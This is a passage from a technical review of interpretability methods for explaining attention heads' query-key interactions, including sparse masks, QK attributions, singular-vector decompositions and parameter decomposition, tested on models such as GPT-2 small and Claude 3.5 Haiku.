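If the retained pairs reflect the model, separate training runs should find mostly the same ones. Two random masks that each keep 25,000 of layer 6's live entries would share about 1,300, or 5 per cent, so agreement has to exceed that. The comparison is easy if only the mask is retrained, because the features stay the same. If the transcoders are also retrained, one first has to match features between runs. A stable number of live features isn't enough, because two runs can have equally many without sharing features or retained pairs.

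Measuring the error on text that wasn't used to train the mask can also reveal overfitting. The mask starts with 69 million multipliers, and some may end up fitting coincidences in the training text. Wynroe and Sharkey don't specify whether they held out any text for this. A different kind of text, such as code or another language, would be a harder test, because the mask may have dropped pairs that occur only there.

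Changing the dictionary size would show how much the number of retained pairs depends on how finely the dictionary splits features. Wynroe and Sharkey varied the size but don't report how the number of retained pairs changed. If a larger dictionary doubled that number at the same error, the count would reflect the dictionary more than the heads.

### Planting known pairs

The most conclusive test uses data for which the right answer is known. Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic activations from 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features. In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the planted features, and the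 fourth recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

Masks also favour common pairs, so the average KL could likewise be low even if most planted pairs were lost. A good test would plant pairs of very different frequencies and report recovery separately for rare and common ones. Wynroe and Sharkey don't report a planted test. Their closest equivalent is the name task. In the existing account of that task, the heads attend to names, but there is no list of feature pairs to check against.

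Lee and colleagues planted query-key interactions to test a method that doesn't use a mask. They trained a single attention head to find the one item out of 16 whose hidden variables matched the query's. When they swapped the parts of two keys that the method linked to these variables, all the attention moved from one item to the other. Swapping random parts of the same size moved much less attention.

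Their experiment also shows that planted counts can mislead. When the hidden variables needed more dimensions than the head had, the trained head developed interactions between variables that were unrelated in the task. A mask that kept those interactions would describe the head correctly, but it would seem to have too many pairs when compared with the task's design.

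## Can the important pairs be found without a penalty?

Training a mask requires a large sample of text, a penalty strength and a multiplier for every entry of the feature map. A researcher who already has trained features can instead sort the pairs directly, either by their entries in the feature map, which uses the weights alone, or by how much each pair adds to an attention score on a particular prompt.

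### Ranking by weights alone

Sorting by weights doesn't require any text or running the model. An informal post, *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, tried it on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The author took a public sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features for the residual stream one layer earlier. The author multiplied each feature's decoder vector by the layer's normalisation coefficients, then by a head's $W_Q$ to get a query vector and by its $W_K$ to get a key vector. The dot products between the query and key vectors form a table of about 250 million entries per head. The calculation leaves out the model's rotary position embeddings.

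The author often found the connections "(somewhat) meaningful", but those in QK circuits were generally harder to interpret than those in OV circuits. In head 0, a single query feature for numerical patterns in lists appeared in 14 of the 31 largest entries, paired with features that included interviews, punctuation and legal cases. The author suggests that the normalisation coefficients amplify certain features, which would explain why those features recur in several heads. If so, the largest entries are large partly because a few feature vectors are long.

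Several entries can also describe one interaction. In head 7, a feature for LaTeX commands and a feature for conjunctions each had an entry of about 0.28 with itself and about −0.28 with the other. A single direction can produce this pattern if the two features point opposite ways along it in both queries and keys. The post doesn't test whether any of these pairs affect attention when the model runs. Raw entries also don't reflect how active the features usually are or whether they ever occur together.

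Liu and Deng ran such a test. They computed the table for autoencoder features in three models and applied a softmax to each row, as if a query feature could attend to every feature in the dictionary. They then looked for query specialists and key hubs. A query specialist gives more than 95 per cent of this simulated attention to ten key features in at least one head. A key hub receives, on average, more than 25 per cent of the attention of its ten strongest query features. The table shows the average share of each kind across layers.

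| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

These shares depend on the thresholds and the dictionary. Lowering the first threshold to 50 per cent raises Llama's share of query specialists to 21.1 per cent. Llama's dictionaries also have twice as many features as those for Gemma-2-9B, so each feature competes with more features in the simulated softmax. If a larger dictionary splits one feature's vector into two halves, each half has half the score.

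To test whether the weights predicted real attention, Liu and Deng removed up to 100 specialists or hubs per layer, each on the prompt where it was most active. As a control, they removed a feature that was active on the same token and had a decoder vector of similar length, but met neither criterion in any head. Removing a query specialist changed the attention of the predicted head more than the control did in 93 to 100 per cent of comparisons, typically by a factor of about 100. Removing a key hub changed the attention from later tokens more than the control did in 88 to 98 per cent of comparisons, by a median factor of 9 to 37 depending on the layer.

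So weights alone can identify features that influence a head, though the effects were often modest. In 16 of the 18 layers tested for query specialists, the median KL divergence between the original and changed patterns was between 0.01 and 0.06 nats. The comparison may also favour the selected features, because each was at its peak activation while its control could be only weakly active. Liu and Deng didn't check whether the attention that changed was on the ten key features selected using the weights, so their test supports a ranking of features more than a ranking of pairs.

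The strongest features may also be hard to label. In most layers of both Gemma models, features linked to a coherent group of output tokens had lower attention scores than other features.

### Ranking by contribution on a prompt

Kamath and colleagues rank pairs by $a_i c_j M_{ij}$, each pair's contribution to a particular attention score, which depends on how active both features are. They computed these contributions, which they call QK attributions, for Claude 3.5 Haiku using sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer.

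Their expansion keeps the reconstruction error on each side, so it has nine groups of terms instead of four, and five of them involve an error. The nine groups add up to the model's score if one treats the normalisation as linear on that prompt. Keeping the error terms shows how much of the score the features fail to explain. If error terms contribute 4 of a score of 6, even a complete list of feature pairs accounts for at most a third of the score.

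A reader can go through the terms pair by pair or add up all the terms for one feature. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers both views for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Its lists describe the original heads only indirectly, because they explain the attention of learned units called Lorsa. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced these units as a sparse replacement for attention layers.

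#### Head loadings

Even a short prompt has too many scores to inspect, and each score has its own list of pairs. Kamath and colleagues narrow the search with head loadings, which measure how much each head contributes to one feature's influence on another.

Take a source feature with activation $z_1$ and vector $f_1$ at position $s$, and a target feature with activation $z_2$ and vector $f_2$ at position $t$ in the next layer. The loading of head $h$ is

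$$z_1 z_2 \left(f_2^\top W_O^h W_V^h f_1\right) A^h_{ts}$$

where $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ are the matrices that determine what the head copies. The part in brackets measures how well the copied source feature matches the target, and $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention weight. A high loading identifies a head worth examining, and QK attributions then explain why its attention weight is high.

The calculation is simple only between adjacent layers. Information can pass through one head or none in each layer, so with 12 heads per layer there are 13⁵, or about 371,000, possible routes across five layers. Having features at every layer limits each connection to a single head at a time. However, attributions through MLP sublayers are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

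### What the attributions found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the Aunt Sally prompt, head loadings identified roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads as carrying "Sally" to the prediction. Kamath and colleagues weakened the key-side features for names of aunts and uncles in those heads, but only where the heads computed their scores. This made the model predict generic aunt names. They needed to change so many heads partly because later heads compensated. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

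In an earlier step on the same prompt, the "Sally" token picks up the information that "Aunt" came before it. Here, query-side features for first names interacted with key-side features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". Kamath and colleagues don't report an intervention on this step. They also set aside the effect of position, although "Sally" should attend to the nearest title if the text contains several.

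The Aunt Mary Sue prompt involved two separate matches, one on "Mary" and one on names of aunts and uncles, and mixed pairs contributed only weakly. Suppose the two matches add 3 and 2 to the score. If the head compared queries and keys along a single direction, the two mixed contributions would also have to multiply to 6, so at least one would be 2.4 or more. Because the mixed contributions are weak, the attributions show, without an intervention, that the head uses at least two independent directions.

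When prompted in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model predicts "grand" (large). Suppressing query-side features for opposites in the relevant heads made it predict synonyms of "petit" instead, such as "faible". Suppressing key-side features for adjectives had a similar but weaker effect.

#### Choosing an answer

Another prompt asked what year World War II ended and offered A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865). In the heads that carried "B" to the answer, key-side features for a correct answer interacted with a query feature that fires when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. They also interacted with the query bias, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when there is a question to answer.

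To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens for option B. In two other versions of the test, they also strengthened those features on option A or option C. They say the resulting changes in the model's answer validate the mechanism. They couldn't fully trace how the model had marked 1945 as correct, because reconstruction errors obscured the inputs from other tokens.

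#### Checking a statement

When prompted to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", the model outputs "Yes". If "red" replaces "yellow", it outputs "No". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to determine the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, they found heads that attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, which they call concordance heads, and others that did so when the two didn't match, which they call discordance heads.

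The "yellow" query feature and "banana" key feature together raised the scores of concordance heads and lowered those of discordance heads. "Red" and "banana" had the opposite effects. In the "yellow" prompt, Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" query feature and weakened a "yellow" one. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of even one such head could reverse the answer.

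The same heads responded to the sum 18 + 5 = 23, where a query feature for numbers five apart interacted with a key feature for "5", again with opposite signs in the two kinds of head. This suggests that the heads check more generally whether properties match. A list of feature pairs would need a separate entry for each combination, such as bananas with yellow and bananas with red.

The steering experiments are stronger evidence than feature descriptions, because they change the model's behaviour in the predicted direction. But they change features rather than pairs, so suppressing a key feature removes its interactions with every query feature and with the query bias and error. Testing one pair would require subtracting only that pair's contribution from the score and leaving both features in place.

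### From one prompt to a whole head

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) applied QK attributions to heads of the same model on a much wider range of text. One head linked the end of a line of verse to an earlier rhyme. When it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", it combined a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

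For other heads, one prompt may reveal little. The model splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and one head attends from the second part to the first. On individual examples, the attributions paired a feature for the three-digit ending with a feature for "1". This pairing seemed to cover every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues varied only the year in a sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had shown.

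The multiple-choice head also played a similar role in sentiment classification and dialogue. It matched content marked as relevant with a token where the model was about to use that content, but through different features. The researchers then used the head's weights to find features with keys similar to that of the "correct answer" feature. The closest ones also marked relevant content, although they were nearly orthogonal to "correct answer" in the residual stream. It is therefore possible to find a first pair from a prompt and use the weights to look for related ones. Luger and colleagues examined only a handful of examples, however, and weren't fully convinced that the head has a single function.

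### Competition between keys

A QK attribution explains a key's attention score, but the key's attention weight also depends on the scores of every other key. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions for all the keys, including negative contributions, but have no automatic way to pick out the negative contributions that matter.

Luger and colleagues studied a head that shows why this is a problem. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other. With the averages subtracted, a country's query had a mean cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. The foreign city therefore seems to get the most attention mainly because the head lowers the scores of the other four. Looking only at the largest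 terms in the foreign city's own score could miss that reason entirely.

In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) address part of the problem. They split attention scores into contributions from earlier heads, MLPs and embeddings, and rank these components by the standard deviation of their contributions across keys. A component that adds the same amount to every key's score ranks last. On the name task in GPT-2 small, they recovered the three known connections between groups of heads.

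The same measure could rank feature pairs, but it has its own weakness. For example, if three pairs give keys A, B and C scores of 6, 1 and 4, A receives 0.88 of the attention.

| Pair | Added to A, B, C | Contribution to A's score | Standard deviation across keys | Attention on A without the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Y | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Z | 0, −3, 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.79 |

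Ranking by contribution to A's score puts X first, although removing X changes nothing. Ranking by the standard deviation corrects this and also finds Z, but it places Z above Y, even though removing Y does far more damage. A mask trained on the KL divergence between attention patterns accounts for the competition, because its error is measured after the softmax.

### When to rank and when to mask

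Ranking scales better than a mask. Luger and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features, for which a full feature map would have 100 trillion entries per head. A mask with that many multipliers is infeasible. Ranking the pairs on a single prompt involves only the active features. If 300 were active on each side, there would be 90,000 terms to sort.

A ranking also keeps redundant pairs and pairs that cancel each other, whereas a mask may drop them. A rare pair's importance depends on its contribution on the given prompt, not on how often the pair occurs in the training text.

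That advantage disappears when the contributions are averaged over many prompts to get a global list. A pair that adds 4 to the score in 1 per cent of cases contributes 0.04 on average, while a pair that adds 0.6 in half of all cases contributes 0.3. Averaging only over the cases where a pair is active reverses the order, but may fill the top of the list with pairs that are rarely active.

Ranking the pairs doesn't determine how many to keep, either. For token links, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* keeps the largest contributions until they reach a set share of the total, such as 80 or 90 per cent. This rule is harder to apply to feature pairs because their terms can be positive or negative. If the terms are 10, −9 and 1, the score is 2, and the first term alone is 500 per cent of it. Measuring shares by absolute value avoids percentages above 100, but the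 terms kept may still add up to the wrong score. In this example, the first two terms make up 95 per cent of the absolute total but sum to 1, which is half the score.

A more direct way to set the cut-off would be to add pairs for all the keys until the resulting attention pattern is close enough to the true one. Kamath and colleagues don't report how many pairs that would take. Their rankings identified features that changed the model's behaviour, but there is better evidence that the pairs kept by the GPT-2 mask are together enough to reproduce attention.

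## Do queries and keys interact through single feature pairs or through larger subspaces?

Masks and rankings both explain attention through feature pairs, each of which compares one query direction with one key direction. Some heads have to compare many directions at once, such as a head that attends to an earlier copy of the current token, whatever that token is. The number of independent directions in a comparison is its rank. A feature pair has rank one, so a comparison of higher rank appears in a feature map as many pairs.

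### One partner for each feature

In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tried a method that allows only the simplest kind of interaction, which they call QK diagonalization. Two encoders read a head's queries and keys and turn them into features, and query feature $i$ may interact only with key feature $i$:

$$\hat{e}_{ts} = \sum_i a_i(t)\, c_i(s)$$

In a feature map, this would leave only the entries on the diagonal. The softmax then turns the scores into a reconstructed pattern $R$. Training minimises the mean squared error between $R$ and the true pattern $P$, plus several sparsity penalties:

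$$\text{MSE}(R,P) + \lambda_Q \sum_{i,t} |a_i(t)| + \lambda_K \sum_{i,s} |c_i(s)| + \lambda_{QK} \sum_{i,t,s} |a_i(t)\,c_i(s)| + \lambda_{-}N$$

The first two terms are separate L1 penalties on the query and key activations. The third applies only when both halves of a feature fire, which is when the feature changes a score. The last term, $N$, adds up the negative values that the encoders produce before the activation function sets them to zero. A feature whose value is always negative never fires, and this penalty pushes that value up towards zero so that the feature can fire again. The penalty can be very weak because it acts on most tokens, while the L1 penalties act only when a feature fires.

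The researchers also trained on all the heads in a layer together, with learned weights that set how much each feature adds to each head's scores. In another variation, the features predicted the attention pattern directly, without a softmax.

None of this worked well enough, because it was hard to get the normalised error down to about 0.25 while keeping L0 well below the head dimension. (An error of 1 on such a scale usually means the reconstruction is no better than a constant guess.) The head dimension is a natural limit because the dot product of a query and a key is already a sum of one-to-one products, one per coordinate, so a decomposition with that many active features doesn't simplify it.

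The 1,000 or so features that contributed nearly all of the effect were induction features, which match the current token with an earlier occurrence of it or something similar. Many were easy to interpret and quite specific. One handled surnames, another syllables in words starting with C or K, and a third words for directions. In runs on a single head, the other features were usually dead or almost never active. In runs on several heads, some features cancelled out when the head weights could take either sign. This puzzled Jermyn and colleagues, because the cancelling features raised L0 without reducing the error.

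They suspect that no reasonable number of rank-one features can reproduce how attention patterns form, though something may instead have been wrong with the training. They suspect this partly because adding features did not reduce the error at a given L0, although it does in autoencoders. They therefore turned to high-rank features, whose encoders are matrices. Each feature produces a short vector for the query and another for the key, and the dot product of the two contributes to the attention score. They don't report results for this version. They had worked on the method only briefly, and they ask readers to treat all these findings like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

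### Why one-to-one matching can fail

The GPT-2 small mask let any query feature interact with any key feature, and it reproduced attention patterns closely with 14 to 20 active features each for queries and for keys. A one-to-one scheme may need many more active features to represent the same interactions.

A single rank-one feature can represent a group of query-key pairs only when all the query features in the group interact with the same key features in the same proportions. In layer 10, for example, one query feature fires where a name would make sense, another fires on titles, and both interact with a key feature for names. A single one-to-one feature can cover both pairs if its query encoder responds in either case. But if the title feature also interacts with a key feature for surnames, and the other query feature does not, covering the pairs requires a second one-to-one feature,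 and a title activates both one-to-one features.

At the lower end of the retained count, each live query feature in layer 6 has about 13 partners per head. If every partner needed its own copy of the query feature, 14 active features would become about 186 active copies, almost three times the head's 64 dimensions. Shared partners would reduce this number, but the estimate shows how a modest feature map can exceed the limit Jermyn and colleagues wanted to stay under. The pairing rule may not be the only reason the results differ. The two projects also used different error measures, and the GPT-2 transcoders read the residual stream instead of the queries and keys.

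### Splitting a head along its singular vectors

There is also an exact one-to-one decomposition that requires no training. It starts by combining the head's two matrices into one, $\Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, then splits $\Omega$ into rank-one parts. Without biases, the attention score becomes

$$e_{ts} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{k=1}^{d} \sigma_k\,(x_t \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

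Each term depends on the attending token's component along one direction, $u_k$, and the other token's component along a paired direction, $v_k$. The singular value $\sigma_k$ sets the term's strength. The $u_k$ are orthogonal to one another, and so are the $v_k$. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 such terms, so if it uses more than 64 features on the query or key side, they can't all have their own singular direction.

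Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, counted how many terms account for a score. For each pair of tokens, they discarded the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise and counted the rest. If the terms are 5, 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2, the last four sum to zero, so the count is two. The discarded terms can be large, but they cancel out.

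They ran 256 prompts from the name task through GPT-2 small and examined heads that gave more than half their attention to one token, leaving out attention to the first token. The count was typically 20 or fewer, and often only two or three. It varied with what the head does:

| Head | Role | Singular directions used |
|---|---|---|
| L4H11 | Attends to the previous token | Mainly one |
| L8H6 | Helps steer name movers away from the repeated name | About six |
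| L9H9 | Name mover | A larger set, with some directions recurring often |
| L3H0 | Attends to an earlier copy of the token | A broad set |

These differences make sense, because recognising the previous token may take only one direction, whereas checking whether two tokens are identical involves most of what the head can read about them. The low counts don't seem to depend on the name task, since the first 21 tokens of 256 unrelated texts gave similar results.

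The selected directions matter to the model's behaviour. Franco and Crovella subtracted the part of an earlier head's output that lay along the directions a later head was using. In almost every case they tested, this weakened the model's preference for the right name, and adding the same part a second time strengthened it. These interventions were small. When they changed only what the later head read, the altered vector generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the original.

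### Finding the smallest causal subspace

The 2024 count leaves out the competition between keys. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, took it into account. They looked for the smallest subspace, and the smallest set of earlier components writing into it, without which the head would not have attended to the token. In a poster on the same work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, they define relative attention as a token's score minus the average score of the other $n-1$ tokens:

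$$\tilde{e}_{ts} = e_{ts} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r \ne s} e_{tr}$$

Anything that raises all the scores equally cancels out. In the earlier example with keys A, B and C, pair Y adds 2 to the relative attention on A, pair Z adds 1.5 and pair X adds nothing. This ranking matches how much removing each pair reduces the attention on A. The formula is also linear, so it splits into contributions from the singular directions in the same way a score does. The search then keeps the smallest set of directions whose contributions reach the total.

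Relative attention is positive whenever a token gets more than an equal share of the attention, but it can also be positive when the token gets less. With scores of 1, 3 and −5, the first token has a relative attention of 2 because the other two scores average −1, but it receives only 0.12 of the attention because one of those scores is 3.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) found that this linear stand-in for the softmax had let irrelevant components into the results. The revised method computes the real attention weight. It treats each earlier component's output along each singular direction as a separate candidate, ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the weight, and removes them in order until the weight falls below a threshold. On the name task, the average number of connections in a circuit fell from 639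 to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B.

Most of the remaining connections used a single singular direction. This is some evidence for rank-one interactions, but the result partly reflects the search method, which stops as soon as the attention drops. The search can therefore miss directions that the head also uses to produce the attention. For example, a head could compare six directions and still lose its attention when only two are removed.

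The directions also change from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the name mover head L9H9 received very different inputs depending on whether the correct name came first or second. When the name came second, the head matched on a signal that an automated labelling method described as the second item in a parallel pair, but when it came first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A head's comparison can therefore look simpler on a single prompt than it is across all prompts.

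The labels need some caution. One language model described each signal and another judged the description. The judge accepted the description significantly more often on the signal's strongest examples than on random text for 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 small, but only 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B.

### Do singular vectors match features?

Singular directions help with interpretation only if they correspond to something the model represents. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* tests whether they do in a toy model whose features are visible. The model stores 20 features in 10 dimensions and has one attention head, trained to attend when one chosen feature is in the query token and another is in the key token. After training, the head's matrix had one large singular value, and the two singular vectors for that value pointed along the two chosen features.

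The paper proves that the trained matrix in this case has rank one, and that its singular vectors match the features exactly if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise, the singular vectors shift predictably. In simulations with features spread about as unevenly as those in GPT-2, the average cosine between features and singular vectors was still above 0.75.

A larger toy model had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 feature pairs of different importance. Each feature pair had its own pair of singular vectors, and the more important pairs had larger singular values. When the head had to handle more features than it had dimensions, some features shared singular vectors, although most singular vectors still matched one feature.

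In a real model the features are unknown, so the paper tests a consequence instead. If singular vectors match features, only a few terms should contribute much when a head attends to a token. For $n$ terms $v_k$, it measures

$$S = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k |v_k|\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k v_k^2}$$

which is 1 when all the terms are the same size and $1/n$ when only one is nonzero. In heads that Pythia-160M uses for the name task, $S$ fell over the course of training. As a control, the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values, and the decline disappeared. A few large singular values therefore can't explain the result. In fact, the biggest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values.

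By the end of training, one to four directions were typically enough to reach the relative attention in these heads. This count is less reliable than $S$ because it ignores cancellation. For example, if the terms are 4, 3, −3 and −2, the total is 2. The first term alone exceeds that, so the count is one even though the other terms are large. Some heads did not become strongly sparse, and the paper suggests this may be because they use more features.

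### Isolating a chosen feature

Singular directions come without labels. Lee and colleagues work the other way round, choosing a feature first and then looking for the directions a head uses to compare it. They collect queries together with two kinds of keys, $k_+$, which match the query on that feature, and $k_-$, which do not. Ideally, everything else about the keys is the same. They then compute the contrastive covariance

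$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k_+^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k_-^\top\big]$$

Each average is a table showing how the coordinates of queries and keys vary together. Anything that doesn't depend on whether the key matches appears in both tables, so subtracting one from the other removes it. In a simple case, a hidden variable $z$ is either 1 or −1, the query is $z\,b$, and the key is $z\,a$ if it matches and $-z\,a$ if it doesn't. The two averages are $ba^\top$ and $-ba^\top$, so their difference $\Delta C$ is $2ba^\top$, which has rank one and contains both directions, $a$ and $b$. For more complicated features, a singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the directions. The researchers take the rank to be the smallest number of singular values whose squares add up to at least 99 per cent of the total for all the singular values.

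They tested the method on the task in which a head has to find one item out of 16. The two hidden variables each had 2 to 6 dimensions in 8-dimensional heads and 4 to 12 in 16-dimensional heads. The method found the correct rank of both variables when they had fewer dimensions in total than the head. When they had more, the recovered ranks were wrong.

This test also showed that the feature a researcher defines may not be the unit a head uses. When there was enough room, the heads split a variable into its coordinates and compared each one independently, so what the researchers had defined as one three-dimensional feature became three rank-one comparisons.

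#### Categories and boxes in language models

Lee and colleagues studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that pick out items of a requested category from a list. The contrastive covariance for each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) had rank one, and together the categories spanned a five-dimensional subspace. Swapping two keys' components in this subspace moved attention from an item in one category to an item in another. The effect was much larger than with a random five-dimensional subspace, but some attention stayed on the original item, so these heads probably also use other features.

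The rank of one may partly follow from the set-up. With the requested category fixed, the queries are likely to be similar. If they vary independently of the keys, $\Delta C$ is the average query multiplied by the difference between the average keys, which always has rank one. The rank of one is therefore weak evidence that the head's own comparison is that simple.

A second experiment used prompts that placed nine objects in nine labelled boxes and asked where one of the objects was. A model can answer by order, matching the second object with the second box, or by the object's identity. The comparison by order usually had rank 2 or 3, and the comparison by identity had rank 9 or 10. Neither rank seemed to depend on how many objects the prompts contained. Swapping two keys' components in either subspace moved some of the attention, and swapping them in both subspaces moved most of it. Swapping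 components in random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

The method can also show how much of each score the chosen features explain. In the box task, order and identity explained only part of the scores. Unlike a mask, the method can only find features that someone already knows to look for.

### How rank inflates the number of pairs

A comparison with only a few dimensions can fill much of a feature map. Suppose a head matches months, and a dictionary has a query feature and a key feature for each month. In the head's query and key spaces, the twelve features are evenly spaced around a circle, so the score for two months is 8 times the cosine of the angle between them. Of the map's 144 entries, 120 are nonzero, all from one two-dimensional comparison.

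If a text contains all twelve months, a query for any month gives 0.58 of its attention to the same month and 0.20 to each neighbour. Keeping only these pairs leaves 36 entries and a KL divergence of about 0.065 nats. Also keeping months two places apart raises the count to 60 and lowers the divergence to about 0.001. Training a mask could adjust the remaining values and lower the divergence slightly further. Depending on the tolerance, a mask would contain 36 or 60 interactions, a singular value decomposition would give two directions, and a person might describe a single rule.

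A finer dictionary makes the difference larger. With 24 features on each side of the same circle, keeping pairs up to 30 degrees apart takes 120 entries instead of 36, even though the head hasn't changed. The mask also hides how simple the comparison is. The full map has rank 2, but keeping only the 36 entries raises its rank to 12.

A similar effect probably contributes to the number of entries retained in GPT-2 small. The 12 heads in a layer have at most 768 singular directions between them, so 25,000 to 51,000 retained entries amount to about 33 to 66 per direction, too many for all of them to be independent comparisons. But counting directions can give too low a number, because one direction may be used for several unrelated feature pairs that rarely occur together. So the number of meaningful interactions could be well below the number of pairs but still above the number of directions.

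One way to investigate this would be to group retained pairs that involve related features, then calculate the rank of each group in the original, unmasked map. For a group of 60 pairs, a rank of two would suggest one shared comparison, while pairs in a group with a rank close to 60 would be better described as separate interactions.

Another option is to penalise rank directly. Jermyn and colleagues tried this before QK diagonalization, training a wide attention layer with many simple heads to imitate a layer of an existing model. Their penalty was based on the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which works like an L1 penalty on the number of directions. For each head, they multiplied the nuclear norms of the QK and OV matrices and raised the product to a power between ½ and 1. In theory, this splits unrelated rules into separate rank-one heads but keeps a many-dimensional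 match in one head. They found heads that seemed to perform induction and others that followed a single rule about specific tokens, but the results were always somewhat messy, most likely because the training was poorly tuned.

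## Does splitting the query and key weights give a sparser account?

The nuclear norm penalty that Jermyn and colleagues tried simplifies a head's weights, but it requires training a new attention layer. Bushnaq and colleagues keep the original layer and split each of its weight matrices into a sum of simple parts. Pairing the parts of the query matrix with those of the key matrix gives a list of interactions much like a feature map. The training loss of their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), includes a sparsity penalty on the number of parts needed for an input, but no limit on the number of pairs.

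VPD has two predecessors. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split a network's parameters into components that add up to the original. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, called that method impractical because it takes too much compute and is sensitive to training settings. They switched to rank-one components, which take far less memory than components the size of the whole network. Both groups worked mainly with toy models, whereas VPD covers all the attention and MLP matrices of a small language model.

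### Rank-one parts and a remainder

VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

On an input $x$, part $c$ has activation $V_c \cdot x$ and adds $U_c$ times that activation to the output. The parts have rank one, like the terms of a singular value decomposition, but their directions don't have to be orthogonal, and there can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact. Training pushes $\Delta$ towards zero, and $\Delta$ is never counted as necessary.

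### How the penalty selects parts

A second network predicts a number $g$ between 0 and 1 for every part at every token position. Bushnaq and colleagues call it the part's causal importance. At 1, the part has to stay. At 0, removing the part completely or partly should leave the model's output unchanged. Unlike a multiplier in a mask, $g$ only sets a lower limit on how much of the part remains:

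$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

At each training step, VPD chooses values of $r$, multiplies the parts by $m$, and runs the model. The loss includes the KL divergence between the original next-token predictions and the new ones.

The predictor is a transformer that reads the inputs to all the decomposed matrices across the whole text, including later tokens. Its layer sizes imply roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the decomposed model has. The parts can run without the predictor, but it identifies which of them matter on a given token.

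The minimality penalty keeps the importances low. For $N$ token positions, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n,c} g_{nc}^{\,p}$$

The exponent $p$ falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training, because large exponents were easier to optimise in the earlier project. At $p = 2$, two parts with an importance of 0.5 add a total of 0.5 to the penalty, while one part with an importance of 1 adds 1, so the penalty favours spreading importance over several parts. At $p = 0.4$, the two half-important parts add about 1.52 and the single part still adds 1, so the penalty favours concentrating importance in one part. The exponent drops below 1 after about 62 per cent of the run, and from then on the penalty increasingly resembles a count of the parts with non-zero importance.

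A rank-one part can still combine two unrelated computations that rarely occur together. Splitting it wouldn't lower the minimality penalty, because one of the two new parts would be important whenever the old one was. VPD therefore adds a frequency term:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1+s_c), \qquad s_c = \sum_n g_{nc}^{\,p}$$

If a part is fully important at 100 positions, its contribution before dividing by $N$ is about 666. Two parts that are each fully important at 50 positions together contribute about 567, so splitting now lowers the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this form largely by trial and error, but they also give a reason based on description length. An error in a frequently used part affects more predictions, so specifying that part takes more bits of precision.

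### Ablations chosen to do damage

The 2025 version drew each $r$ at random, which can miss the most harmful combinations. Suppose 100 supposedly unneeded parts contribute to a score, half adding 0.1 each and half subtracting 0.1 each. Removing them all leaves the score unchanged. Random values of $r$ typically shift it by about 0.3, but keeping only the positive parts shifts it by 5.

VPD uses random ablations and also searches for ablations that increase the error, adjusting $r$ by gradient ascent. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without this search, they could later find ablations of unneeded parts that made the reconstruction worse than random. Training against the search also discourages a decomposition from dropping parts that cancel each other.

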